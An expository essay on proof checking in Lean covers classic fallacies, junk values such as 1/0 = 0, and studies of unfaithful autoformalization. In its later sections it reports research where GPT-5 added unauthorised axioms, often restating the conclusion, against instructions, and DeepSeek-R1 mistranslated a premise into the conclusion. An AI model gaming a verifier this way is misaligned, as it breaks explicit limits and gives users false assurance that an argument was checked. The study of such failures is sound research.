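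Line 5 takes for granted that there are horses in the middle. In Lean, the writer has to produce one. In this fragment, A is the group from line 3, B is the group from line 4, and p and q are the first and last horses:

```
theorem horses {Horse Colour : Type} (colour : Horse → Colour)
    (A B : Set Horse) (p q : Horse) (hp : p ∈ A) (hq : q ∈ B)
    (hA : ∀ x ∈ A, ∀ y ∈ A, colour x = colour y)
    (hB : ∀ x ∈ B, ∀ y ∈ B, colour x = colour y) :
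    colour p = colour q := by
  obtain ⟨m, hmA, hmB⟩ : ∃ m, m ∈ A ∧ m ∈ B := sorry
  exact (hA p hp m hmA).trans (hB m hmB q hq)
```

The assumptions `hA` and `hB` are that any two horses in the same group have the same colour. The only gap in the proof is the line with `sorry`, which requires a horse m that belongs to both groups. Given such a horse, the last line correctly infers that p matches m and m matches q.

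With three or more horses, at least one horse belongs to both A and B. With two horses, A contains only p and B contains only q, which are different horses, so the groups have none in common. Induction from n = 1 requires a step that works for every n from 1 upwards, so the single failure at n = 1 is enough for Lean to reject the proof.

Starting the induction at n = 2 does not repair the proof. Every later step is valid, but the writer must now prove that any two horses are the same colour, which is false and was the only claim missing from the original argument.

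Grinberg recommends finding such mistakes by tracing the proof on an example where the claim is wrong and looking for the first false conclusion. This works well for the proof that all horses are the same color, but it requires knowing that the claim is wrong. A proof checker rejects an invalid step whether or not the claim is true. If every horse in the world happened to be brown, Lean would still reject the proof at the same step.

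### Why −1 is not 1

The third fallacy hides its error in a rule about square roots:

1. 1 = √1
2. √1 = √((−1) × (−1))
3. √((−1) × (−1)) = √−1 × √−1
4. √−1 × √−1 = −1
5. Therefore 1 = −1.

Line 3 relies on the rule that the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. Mathlib has two versions of this rule for real numbers, one requiring the first factor to be at least zero and the other requiring this of the second. Both factors here are −1, so Lean requires a proof that 0 ≤ −1 whichever version the writer chooses. Line 4 fails in the same way, because the lemma that √x × √x = x also requires x to be at least zero.

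Line 3 fails even in the complex numbers, where √−1 is the imaginary number i and line 4 is correct because i × i = −1. Every complex number except zero has two square roots, so mathematicians pick one, called the principal root, by halving the number's angle. With this choice, the product rule holds for two nonzero numbers only if their angles add up to more than −180° and at most 180°. The number −1 has an angle of 180°, so here the sum is 360°. A proof checker working in the complex numbers would therefore accept line 4 but reject line 3, which would require proving a false statement about angles.

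### Why not every triangle is isosceles

The fourth fallacy depends on a picture. It is a supposed proof that sides AB and AC of any triangle ABC have the same length.

1. Draw the line that halves the angle at A, and the line that crosses BC at its midpoint at a right angle. Let O be the point where they meet.
2. From O, drop a perpendicular to the line AB, meeting it at R, and another to the line AC, meeting it at Q.
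3. The triangles AOR and AOQ have equal angles and share the side AO, so AR = AQ and OR = OQ.
4. O is equally far from B and C, so the right-angled triangles ORB and OQC also match, and RB = QC.
5. AB = AR + RB and AC = AQ + QC, so AB = AC.

Everything up to line 4 is correct whenever the two lines meet in a single point, which they do if AB and AC differ. Line 5 adds lengths along each side, which is valid only if R lies between A and B and Q lies between A and C. But O lies outside the triangle, on the circle through A, B and C, and one of the two perpendiculars meets the extension of its side instead of the side itself. The usual drawing wrongly puts O inside the triangle, where both conditions look obvious.

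For example, if AB is 8 and AC is 6, then AR and AQ are both 7, and RB and QC are both 1. R lies between A and B, so AB = AR + RB = 7 + 1, as claimed. But Q lies beyond C, so AC = AQ − QC = 7 − 1, not 7 + 1 as in line 5.

The kernel checks only the formal proof, not the drawing. To replace AQ + QC by AC, the formal proof has to apply a lemma about distances, and that lemma needs a proof that Q lies between A and C, which lines 1 to 4 don't provide. This strictness also makes valid geometry proofs harder to formalize, because they often leave the order of points to the diagram too, and a translator has to supply all of those missing facts before Lean will accept the proofs.

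### Dividing by zero is allowed

It may seem surprising, then, that Lean allows division by zero. According to the Lean reference manual, dividing the natural number 5 by 0 gives 0, and 8 − 20 is also 0 because natural numbers cannot be negative. In the same way, 1/0 = 0 and 2 − 3 = 0. Older documentation, Lean's *Natural numbers*, contains this complete and correct theorem:

```
theorem ex : 5 - 10 = 0 :=
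  rfl
```

The same subtraction in the integers gives −5. For real numbers, Mathlib defines both 1/0 and the square root of a negative number as 0. People often call these default values junk values, since nobody is meant to use them.

Many false proofs that 1 = 0 depend on a hidden division by zero. On the Lean community's discussion forum, Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, asked whether Lean might accept one of them. Bhavik Mehta replied that such proofs always get stuck at some point because a theorem about division does not apply.

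The proof that 1 = 2 shows how. Instead of cancelling in line 5, divide both sides of line 4 by a − b:

b(a − b) / (a − b) = (a + b)(a − b) / (a − b)

Lean accepts this equation, since dividing equal things by the same thing gives equal results. Both sides are 0/0, which Lean defines as 0, so the equation reduces to 0 = 0. To get from there to b = a + b, the writer must simplify b(a − b) / (a − b) to b. The lemma for that step, `mul_div_cancel_right₀`, requires a proof that a − b ≠ 0, so the default value allows the division but doesn't remove the need for that proof.

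Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, explains why this is safe in general. Some laws of division now hold without any condition, such as (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, which becomes 0 = 0 + 0 at z = 0. Others still need their condition, such as x/x = 1, which would otherwise become 0 = 1 at x = 0. At worst, Paulson argues, the symbol "/" stands for a slightly unusual but well-defined operation, "divide if you can, otherwise give 0". Defining such an operation cannot make any new theorem provable unless the theorem mentions the operation, so it cannot make 1 = 2 provable, because that statement does not mention division.

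Abramov (2025), in *Square root of -1 as a Real*, asked the forum who makes sure that the library's authors remember the conditions their lemmas need. Part of the answer was that the definition of the square root has two branches, one for negative inputs and one for the rest, and a proof about square roots has to deal with both. In the negative branch, the lemma √x × √x = x becomes 0 = x, which is false, and the only way to exclude that branch is to assume that x is at least zero. Without that assumption the lemma is false, so an author who forgot it would be unable to prove the lemma.

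Division could also take a third input, a proof that the divisor is not zero, as it did in de Bruijn's Automath. Anyone writing a fraction would then have to supply that proof immediately. But this makes ordinary calculation awkward. In Mario Carneiro's example, a square root carries a proof that x + y is at least zero, and rewriting x + y as y + x fails because the attached proof is still about x + y. The makers of Lean's library, like those of several other proof assistants, put the conditions in the lemmas instead. A Rocq forum discussion, *Division and Mod by 0*, defends the same convention, arguing that it does not weaken a conventional proof, which checks each division anyway.

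### Strange theorems

A drawback of default values is that they make some true theorems look false. Anyone who reads a/b = 0 will normally conclude that a = 0, as Boldt pointed out, but in Lean b might be 0 instead. Likewise, Mathlib has a theorem that √x = 0 exactly when x ≤ 0, so Lean users can prove that some number other than zero has a square root of zero, which is false under the textbook definition.

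A more elaborate case is the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. The function goes to infinity at 1, so it has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean its value is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is about 0.577. This value follows from the function's definition and the convention that 1/0 = 0. In the thread Boldt started, James Hanson noted that if the value had been 0, some innocent-looking ways of writing the Riemann hypothesis in Lean would have been trivially false. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis avoids this problem by excluding the point 1.

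Such oddities can also arise without default values. Reservoir's *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* includes an example using a form of subtraction that returns "no value" when the result would be negative. Mathlib happens to represent "no value" and infinity by the same object, so one can prove that two minus three is infinity.

All of these theorems have valid proofs, but a reader can misunderstand them by giving a symbol its usual meaning when Lean defines it differently. An AI system that trusts every accepted theorem and reads it like a textbook statement could therefore form a false belief from a valid proof. For example, if a translator used natural numbers for a bank balance, Lean would confirm that someone with 5 euros who spends 10 has exactly 0 left, rather than a debt of 5.

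### What acceptance guarantees

If Lean's logic and the axioms used are consistent together, and the kernel is correct, then an accepted theorem follows from those axioms and the definitions it uses.

A correct kernel implements the rules of the logic without error, so whatever it accepts follows by those rules. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports a second complete checker for Lean and a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. Consistency means that the rules and axioms never prove both a statement and its opposite. Since Lean has a proof that 1 ≠ 2, consistency ensures that nobody can prove 1 = 2. The guarantee would be worthless without consistency, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

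For some theorems, consistency guarantees truth. Suppose Lean proves that every natural number has some property that a computer can check for each number separately. If the theorem were false, there would be a counterexample, and Lean could prove by calculation that this number lacks the property. Lean could then prove both the theorem and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. This argument doesn't work for more complicated theorems, whose truth depends on the truth of the axioms.

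Lean's guarantee depends on the axioms a proof uses, so a careful user has to check them. In the editor, Lean shows a double check mark beside an accepted theorem, but Lean's reference manual warns that the mark appears even if an earlier lemma contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom used by the proof and its lemmas. For `horses`, the list would include `sorryAx`, which shows that the proof is incomplete. If the proof relies on the result of a compiled program that the kernel did not check, the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`. A finished proof in ordinary mathematics should show at most the three standard axioms.

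Even with a clean list, acceptance leaves several things open:

- The premises may be false, as in the argument about toasters.
- The premises may contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows and the theorem says nothing about any real case.
- The original argument may still be invalid. Lean can confirm that 16/64 = 1/4 by ordinary arithmetic, which does nothing to justify striking out the sixes.
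- The formal statement may not mean what its reader thinks it means, as with the missing debt.

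## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

Lean rejects the proof that 1 = 2 because nobody can supply the missing proof that a − b ≠ 0. A translator who sees that error message has an easy way to get rid of it, which is to add a − b ≠ 0 to the assumptions:

```
theorem one_eq_two (a b : ℝ) (h1 : a = b)
    (h2 : a - b ≠ 0) :
    (1 : ℝ) = 2 :=
  absurd (sub_eq_zero.mpr h1) h2
```

The first assumption gives a − b = 0, and the second is that a − b ≠ 0. The lemma `absurd` takes a proof of a statement and a proof of its opposite, and returns a proof of anything. The kernel therefore accepts the theorem. The list of axioms shows no problem either, because the translator added an assumption to one theorem and did not change Lean's axioms. If the translator also keeps the assumption that b is not zero, Lean accepts a longer version that follows all seven lines of the original argument,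 with `h2` as the input that line 5 lacked.

Lean's result is correct here. It certified that if two numbers are equal and their difference is not zero, then 1 = 2. This is true because no two numbers meet both conditions, and the same last line of the proof would also prove 1 = 3 or 1 ≠ 2. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. It is harmless inside Lean, since anyone who wants to use it must first supply two numbers and a proof of each assumption, but it can mislead a reasoner who forgets the assumptions and remembers only that Lean accepted the argument.

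A translator is often right to add a condition that the source omits, such as that x is not zero when a textbook divides by x. Here, though, the new assumption contradicts an old one, and Lean does not check whether a theorem's assumptions are compatible.

### How a translation can go wrong

| Error | Original | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier | Some x has f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y | For every y, some x has f(x) ≥ f(y) |
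| Dropped condition | n/n = 1 for every positive whole number n | n/n = 1 for every natural number n, including 0 |
| Invented axiom | The cat is blue, so the cat is nice | The cat is blue, and blue things are nice, so the cat is nice |
| Conclusion assumed | The cat is blue, so the cat is nice | The cat is blue and the cat is nice, so the cat is nice |
| Contradictory assumptions | a = b, so 1 = 2 | a = b and a − b ≠ 0, so 1 = 2 |

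The quantifier example is adapted from *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), where it concerns the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a highest value. In the formal version, x may depend on y, so choosing x = y makes the statement true of every function.

That error and the last three in the table make a theorem easier to prove, so an invalid argument can pass the check. The dropped condition makes the theorem impossible to prove, because the formal version is false at n = 0. But the effect of dropping a condition depends on whether it was in a premise or a conclusion. Suppose the translator shortens "the shop is open on weekdays" to "the shop is open". If that sentence is a premise, it now supports conclusions about Sundays, but if it is the conclusion, the prover has to show more than the argument claimed.

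Other errors are in definitions. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists faulty patterns that Lean accepts, such as defining a theorem's central concept as `True`, so that everything has the property. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example, a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean translation but does not contain the identity. In another example from the paper, a condition about every loop in a region never used the loop, so a path that stays at one point always satisfied it.

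### How often statements are wrong

To compile in Lean, a formal statement must use names that exist and types that fit. Zhang and colleagues measured how many compiling statements were also faithful. They gave eight systems 227 statements from four university textbooks to translate, and counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and both model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded it at least 9 out of 10.

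The most successful system was a GPT-5.2 agent that could search the library and read Lean's error messages. It produced a compiling statement 87.2% of the time but a faithful one only 57.7% of the time. Human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges had rejected, and confirmed 54 as mistranslations by majority vote, so more than a quarter of the agent's compiling statements were wrong. The other seven systems had smaller gaps between compiling and faithful statements, from 1.3 to 21.2 percentage points, but they also produced far fewer faithful statements.

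With Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 wrote more faithful statements, but also more unfaithful ones that compiled. Without any tools, it produced 54 compiling statements, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127 and rejected 76. A system that keeps editing until the errors stop may remove an error by changing the claim, as in the proof of 1 = 2.

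Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools, produced compiling statements for 94.3% and 96.0% of the textbook claims. GPT-5.2, judging alone this time, rejected 54 of these statements in total. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections using Lean and attributed only four to the translation and the rest to the judge or to a defective textbook statement. The clearest real error was in a statement about the number of different groups with n elements. Lean had, without warning, compared all of them using its standard multiplication, so the count was always 1.

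Those four errors amount to 0.5% of Astra's compiling statements and 1.4% of Opus 5.5's. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and because the same review had missed about one in six of the errors that humans found in older systems' work. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the translation of statements now looks fairly reliable for textbook mathematics, and the judges have become the weaker part. Suppose a judge misclassifies 10% of faithful statements and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are correct, but that falls to 8% if only 1% of the translations are wrong.

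Errors can also remain for years in statements that many researchers use. The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 competition problems, each written both in ordinary language and as a formal statement. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found mismatches between the two versions in more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, including 16 that were unprovable as written. Most of the errors they describe made problems easier, for example by adding a helpful assumption or by asking for a proof about nonnegative numbers only. They classed 81 problems as excessively simplified. On the 36 of these in the validation half of the benchmark, the prover Goedel-V2 proved 86.1% of the faulty statements and 52.8% of the corrected ones.

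*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in 118 of the 371 Lean statements in another benchmark, ProofNet. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks in 13 versions. They found 398 defects that Lean could confirm, such as counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. In one case, N was meant to be the smallest period of a repeating pattern, so the translator assumed that no smaller number was a period. But the formal definition of a period was so loose that every number qualified, so the assumption could never hold and any conclusion followed from it.

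### Comparing a translation with a trusted one

When a trusted formal version of a claim already exists, Lean can help compare a new translation with it. The usual test is mutual provability, where a program tries to prove each statement from the other. If both proofs succeed, the statements are logically equivalent, even when their variable names or order of assumptions differ. Poiroux and colleagues built BEq+, a version of this test that works through a fixed list of proof strategies without a language model. It recognised only 48.3% of the correct translations in their test set, so failing to find a proof does not show that two statements differ.

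The more serious problem is that mutual provability treats unrelated statements as equivalent. An implication is true whenever its conclusion is, so any two theorems imply each other. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, point out that 1 + 1 = 2 is therefore equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean now has proofs of both. Any two false claims are also equivalent, because a false premise implies anything, so a false claim could pass as a translation of any other false claim. When Yu and colleagues tested BEq+ on pairs of unrelated but logically equivalent statements, it accepted 94–96% of them.

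BEq+ does much better on ordinary translations. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) found in *SemantEq* that 95.8% of its acceptances on these were correct. This is partly because its prover is weak. A stronger prover finds more of the irrelevant proofs, so the test gets worse as provers improve.

Li and colleagues solve this by restricting which proofs count. A proof must turn one statement into the other through steps that keep its content recognisable, such as rearranging its parts or rewriting with an equation from the library. A program checks the finished proof object and rejects any proof that ignores the other statement. When a language model wrote the proofs under the best instructions, this audit accepted 81.1% of 407 equivalent pairs and none of 104 non-equivalent ones. Yu and colleagues instead compare assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions.

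Both methods are useful for benchmarks but do little for a reasoner who has just met a doubtful argument, because a new claim has no trusted formal version. If it had one, the reasoner would use that instead of a new translation. Both methods also miss a mistake in the trusted version if the new translation repeats it.

### Testing consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh propose a test that needs no trusted version. It examines what follows from a translation and what the translation follows from:

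1. A program damages the original claim in a known way, for example by swapping two quantifiers or deleting a condition.
2. A language model writes "probes", statements that should be related differently to the original and to the damaged copy.
3. Another model translates the probes into Lean.
4. Lean tries for up to 30 seconds to prove each implication between the translation and a probe, and a program compares the results with those expected from the original.

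Every continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous, which means roughly that inputs within some fixed distance of each other give similar outputs anywhere on the interval. A translation of this theorem that omits the word "closed" would also cover the function 1/x between 0 and 1, which is not uniformly continuous because it climbs without limit near 0. A probe about that function exposes the error.

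The following table gives the share of mistranslations that each method caught when it was set to reject about 3% of faithful translations.

| Method | All errors | Wrong quantifiers | Dropped conditions | Wrong types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to prove the statement | 41.2% | 46% | 62% | 18% |
| Back-translation into English | 58.9% | 66% | 61% | 40% |
| Model judge | 63.3% | 74% | 67% | 42% |
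| Consequence probes | 89.6% | 94% | 93% | 66% |

Fixed rules generated these errors, and the probes target the same kinds of errors, so the 89.6% probably overstates the method's performance. On 384 translations from a real system, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.81, and a model judge's agreement with the experts was 0.58. Type errors, such as using whole numbers where the original meant real ones, remain the hardest to catch. Lean also failed to prove about 7% of the implications it should have proved, and incomplete proof searches accounted for 63% of the false alarms on the real translations.

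Mohammad and Sheikh also describe errors that probes cannot detect, which they call convention drift. In their example, the claim is that a structure-preserving map between groups is injective (never sends two elements to the same place) if only the identity goes to the identity. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and every probe gave the expected result. They attribute such errors to differences of notation, but this one turned a true theorem into a false one. Adding the two members of a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to 3. Mohammad and Sheikh warn that convention drift could contaminate formal libraries. They add a separate test that compares the types in a translation with those expected from the original, and it did flag the monoids.

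The objection to mutual provability also applies here. The method treats two statements as the same if they can be proved equivalent using the library, and any two theorems in the library meet that standard. With an unlimited prover, the trivial statement in which x = y always works would have the same provable consequences as the real theorem about highest values. The probes distinguish them only because 30 seconds is usually too short to prove the real theorem's consequences from scratch.

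### Reading the translation back

In back-translation, a model translates the formal statement back into English, and a model or a person compares the result with the original. Ospanov and colleagues used this method on the miniF2F benchmark to check Herald, a system that translates mathematics into Lean. When Herald had up to 128 attempts per problem, the automatic comparison approved about 97% of its translations, while human experts approved about 66%. With a single attempt, the automatic comparison was slightly stricter than the experts. This reversal is probably because the automatic comparison sometimes makes mistakes, and 128 candidates give it many more chances to approve a wrong translation.

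A good back-translation can also hide a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that occur in optics. The back-translation seemed faithful, but two of the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. One was about having listed all the zeros and the other was about their order, and each would have looked reasonable in English.

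This case led the project to add a vacuity check. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a new, meaningless symbol and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The check would catch the short proof of 1 = 2 above, because `absurd` also proves the meaningless symbol. It would miss the longer version that follows the original seven lines, because that proof ends in 1 = 2. Searching the assumptions for a contradiction would catch both versions, though no program can find every contradiction.

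A related check is to look for proofs of incompatible results. If a problem has only one answer but a prover can show both that it is 3 and that it is 5, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this check to flag 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated.

Such checks are usually right when they flag a statement, but they miss most unfaithful statements. *ProofPatch* (2026) searched formal statements for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. Of the 47 statements it flagged, 45 were faulty, but this test and a looser version of it found only 5–8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and consistent but didn't match the original claim. Errors of this kind can't be detected from the formal text alone, so somebody has to compare it with the original.

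That means relying on a model judge again, though judging a translation is easier than judging a proof. The pair of judges that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with a majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by another system, and 44 of the 46 translations the pair accepted were faithful. But LeanScorer, which combines a model's partial scores, accepted 42% of the small changes in meaning that Yu and colleagues introduced on purpose. An adversary's mistranslation would look more like those changes than like an honest system's ordinary output.

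Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. Pairs of them agreed on between 76% and 91% of the 59 translations, and Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful statements across the whole study.

### When the model writes its own axioms

A proof library defines mathematical terms such as "prime" but not phrases such as "won the most medals", so a model formalizing an argument in ordinary language has to invent the vocabulary. It also has to write the premises itself, often as axioms. The command that lists a theorem's axioms then helps little, because it lists the legitimate premises along with any the model made up.

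*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models take advantage of this. It used 303 logic problems in English, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the premises imply the conclusion, contradict it, or leave it uncertain. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premises as Lean axioms and tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. They could revise their work after error messages, and they attempted every problem three times in each condition.

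Kim and colleagues define formalization gaming by its result: a mistranslation counts if it makes a proof succeed that a faithful translation would not have allowed. This avoids any question about the model's intentions. To look for it, they first let one model do everything in a single pass, under three sets of instructions:

- The model chose its own answer.
- The model had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once towards "true" and once towards "false".
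- The same, with a hint that "a straightforward literal translation" might not be enough and no example of reporting failure.

Unless the premises contradict each other, a faithful translation can succeed in at most one of the two directions, so success in both is a warning sign.

The models showed little sign of gaming. When they chose their own answers, 94–98% of their definite answers were correct, and they said "uncertain" in 27–43% of cases. When told what to prove, they reported failure 40–76% of the time. Between 7 and 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems had proofs both that the conclusion was true and that it was false, but most of these came from errors in the collection itself. One story, for example, has a premise that James works in the lab and another that he does not. At most four such problems remained after the faulty ones were removed. On Multi-LogiEval, 3 to 11 of the 100 problems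 had proofs of both kinds, and the causes included ambiguous questions and real mistranslations.

The hint did have some effect. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 examine 124 wrong answers that rested on an accepted proof, and it found mistranslations in 29 of them. It found them in 34.7% of the answers produced with the hint and 16.0% of those produced without it.

The judge rated the translations for the other 95 wrong answers as faithful. If a translation is faithful and Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, so each of these cases must involve a mislabelled or ambiguous problem, or a mistranslation that the judge missed. A manual check of 50 cases found six missed mistranslations, so gaming may be more common than it appears. In one problem, "a design by Max" was translated as a design that Max adores. The judge missed this even though the reading appears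 in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

### What changed with a separate prover

The obvious safeguard is to prevent the prover from changing the translation. In a second setup, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then received this text and the original English, and had to replace `sorry` with a proof without changing anything else.

GPT-5 often disobeyed. In 107 of 909 runs, it added axioms of its own. Kim and colleagues excluded two cases from faulty problems and classified the rest:

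| What the added axiom did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stated the conclusion | 59 |
| Added common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| Added something with no basis | 13 |
| Contradicted the other axioms | 12 |
| Other mistranslation | 2 |
| Faithful after all | 2 |

GPT-5 mostly invented axioms after failed attempts. On 73 of the 88 problems where it invented any, it did so in some runs but not others, and the runs with invented axioms took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31). Accuracy also suffered on FOLIO, where GPT-5's accepted proofs led to 111 wrong definite answers over the three runs, compared with 21 when it did everything in one pass and chose its own answer. In 90 of the 111, the correct answer was "uncertain".

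DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs, but it made its mistakes earlier, while translating. In one FOLIO problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last Summer Olympics. The proof also needs the rule that whoever won the most medals in the host city won the most at the Games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals in the last Olympics", which is the conclusion itself. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

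A program that compares the two stages catches GPT-5's addition. It doesn't flag DeepSeek-R1's version, because the premise and the proof match, and the model judge missed it too. The scoring was also misleading, because the right answer was "true" and DeepSeek-R1 got credit for a proof that assumed its conclusion. GPT-5 finished its proof but answered "uncertain", acknowledging that the extra axiom was illegitimate. Some of its 107 inventions may therefore have been failed attempts that its final answers did not rely on.

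Separating translator from prover moved the problem because each stage had to work around the other's limits. In a single pass, a model that gets stuck can correct its translation or report that it found no proof. In the two-stage setup, the translator finishes before the prover starts, and the prover cannot send a bad or incomplete translation back. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this design may itself have encouraged the inventions. If the prover cannot complete a proof from the translation it receives, the only thing it can change to get one is the axioms. If the translator detects the difficulty first, it can remove it in advance, and the prover then has no need to change them.

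The prover's half of the problem is simple to fix. A program can insert the proof into the locked text and reject anything that adds to it, instead of relying on the model to obey a request to leave the axioms alone. This would have stopped all 107 inventions, but none of DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations.

The two models date from 2025, and newer ones probably translate better, but contradictory premises led to errors in a more recent system. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a prover that used formal proofs to change 378 answers to logic problems. Of these changes, 52 were wrong, and in 41 of the 52 the formal premises contradicted each other. The system tried to prove each conclusion before its opposite, so it labelled all 41 true. Another 28 changes also rested on contradictory premises and were right only by luck.

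Seventeen of the contradictions came from translating "either … or" in a way that allowed both options when the problem meant exactly one. Others came from turning a remark about the argument, such as "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice", into a premise that could never be true.

Contradictions thus caused most of the wrong changes here but were rare among the mathematical statements that *ProofPatch* examined. A consistency check is therefore more valuable for ordinary-language arguments, and an automatic solver can run it on simple premises like these. The check would have flagged the 41 wrong answers and the 28 that were correct by luck. It would have missed the other ten errors, including all six on FOLIO, where the premises were consistent but did not match the meaning of the English.

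## Whether the translation keeps the flaw

Even if the formal statement matches the claim, the formal proof may not match the argument. Gui and colleagues illustrate this with some simple algebra: from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14, so x = 7. Suppose someone writes 16 instead of 14. The middle step is now wrong, although x = 7 still follows from the first equation. A faithful Lean version keeps the mistake:

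```
theorem solve (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) :
    x = 7 := by
  have h1 : 2 * x = 16 := by linarith
  linarith
```

The word `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and `linarith` tries to prove it by linear arithmetic. Lean reports an error at `h1` because 2x is 14, not 16. A translator can remove the error by changing 16 back to 14 or by deleting the line. Lean accepts the theorem either way, and the reasoner gets no sign that the original argument contained a mistake.

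### Proving a theorem and checking an argument

A prover, unlike a faithful translator, may take any route to the conclusion. *FaithSieve* points out that if a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, showing that a implies c does not establish either step.

Such shortcuts are easy to take in Lean. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do et al., 2025) gives an example where a single `linarith` replaces three steps in the original. In another, the original derives its third claim from its second, but the Lean version derives the third from the first and never uses the second. This can happen because `have` makes everything established so far available to later steps. The last line of the code above has the same problem. If 2x were 16, x would be 8, so concluding that x = 7 is a second mistake. Lean accepts this step because `linarith` can still use the original equation.

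Stronger provers make this problem worse. A prover that could prove every true theorem would replace any bad argument for a true conclusion with a valid proof, so its success would not show whether the original argument was valid.

### What translators do with a planted mistake

To measure how often translators keep mistakes, Gui and colleagues made 2,637 single edits to problems from miniF2F and from MATH-500, another set of competition problems. Each edit did one of three things:

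- changed a number, such as 14 to 16;
- reversed a symbol, such as ≤ to ≥ or + to −;
- deleted the justification for a step but kept its result.

They edited numbers and symbols in both the theorem statements and the proofs, but deleted justifications only in the proofs. A language model then labelled each translation as faithful if it kept the edit, reverted if it restored the original, and unclear otherwise. If the edit had deleted a justification, the translation counted as faithful only if it left the claim unproved or assumed it.

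Seven systems were tested. Four were Lean provers that Gui and colleagues repurposed as translators, and one was a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two specialise in translating whole proofs. They are ProofFlow, built by Cabral and colleagues, and ProofBridge, a small Kimina prover with extra training in translation. The table shows how often each system kept the edit, averaged over the two problem sets and excluding unclear translations.

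| Translator | Number or symbol in the proof | Number or symbol in the statement | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B | 6% | 80% | 51% |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 5% | 69% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 8% | 64% | 30% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 7% | 59% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| ProofBridge | 42% | 72% | 21% |
| ProofFlow | 26% | 56% | 31% |

The five systems that don't specialise in translation kept an edited number or symbol in the proof 6.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for ProofBridge and 26.1% for ProofFlow. So even the specialised systems restored the original more often than not. In one case, the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge changed it back to 2².

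All seven systems followed edits to the statement more often than edits to the proof. Gui and colleagues think this is because translators make the proof agree with the statement. A changed line in a proof conflicts with everything around it, so the translator overrides it. Unfortunately, a convincing but invalid argument is likely to look like this, with one bad line among many good ones. Gemini usually restored the original even when the edit was in the statement, perhaps because it had memorized the problem or worked it out again.

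The percentages leave out the unclear translations, which were very common. In one problem, the edit changed 49 to 48, and one model's entire proof was `by norm_num`, which does the arithmetic without writing out intermediate results, so it doesn't test the edited line either. When unclear translations are included in the total, ProofBridge's lead disappears, because it and ProofFlow each kept about 20% of the number and symbol edits in proofs. The five other systems kept about 2%.

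The results for deleted justifications are less worrying. If a translator supplies the missing reasoning and Lean accepts it, the claim follows from what came before. The reasoner is wrong only if it concludes that the author had justified the claim. The smaller Kimina prover's 51% is also misleading, since about two thirds of its "faithful" translations had an empty proof.

These figures describe what translators do by default. The instructions were to write correct Lean that compiles, with no mention of preserving mistakes. A random change of one number looks like a misprint, which a careful human translator might correct too. Most of the systems were small, and newer ones may do better.

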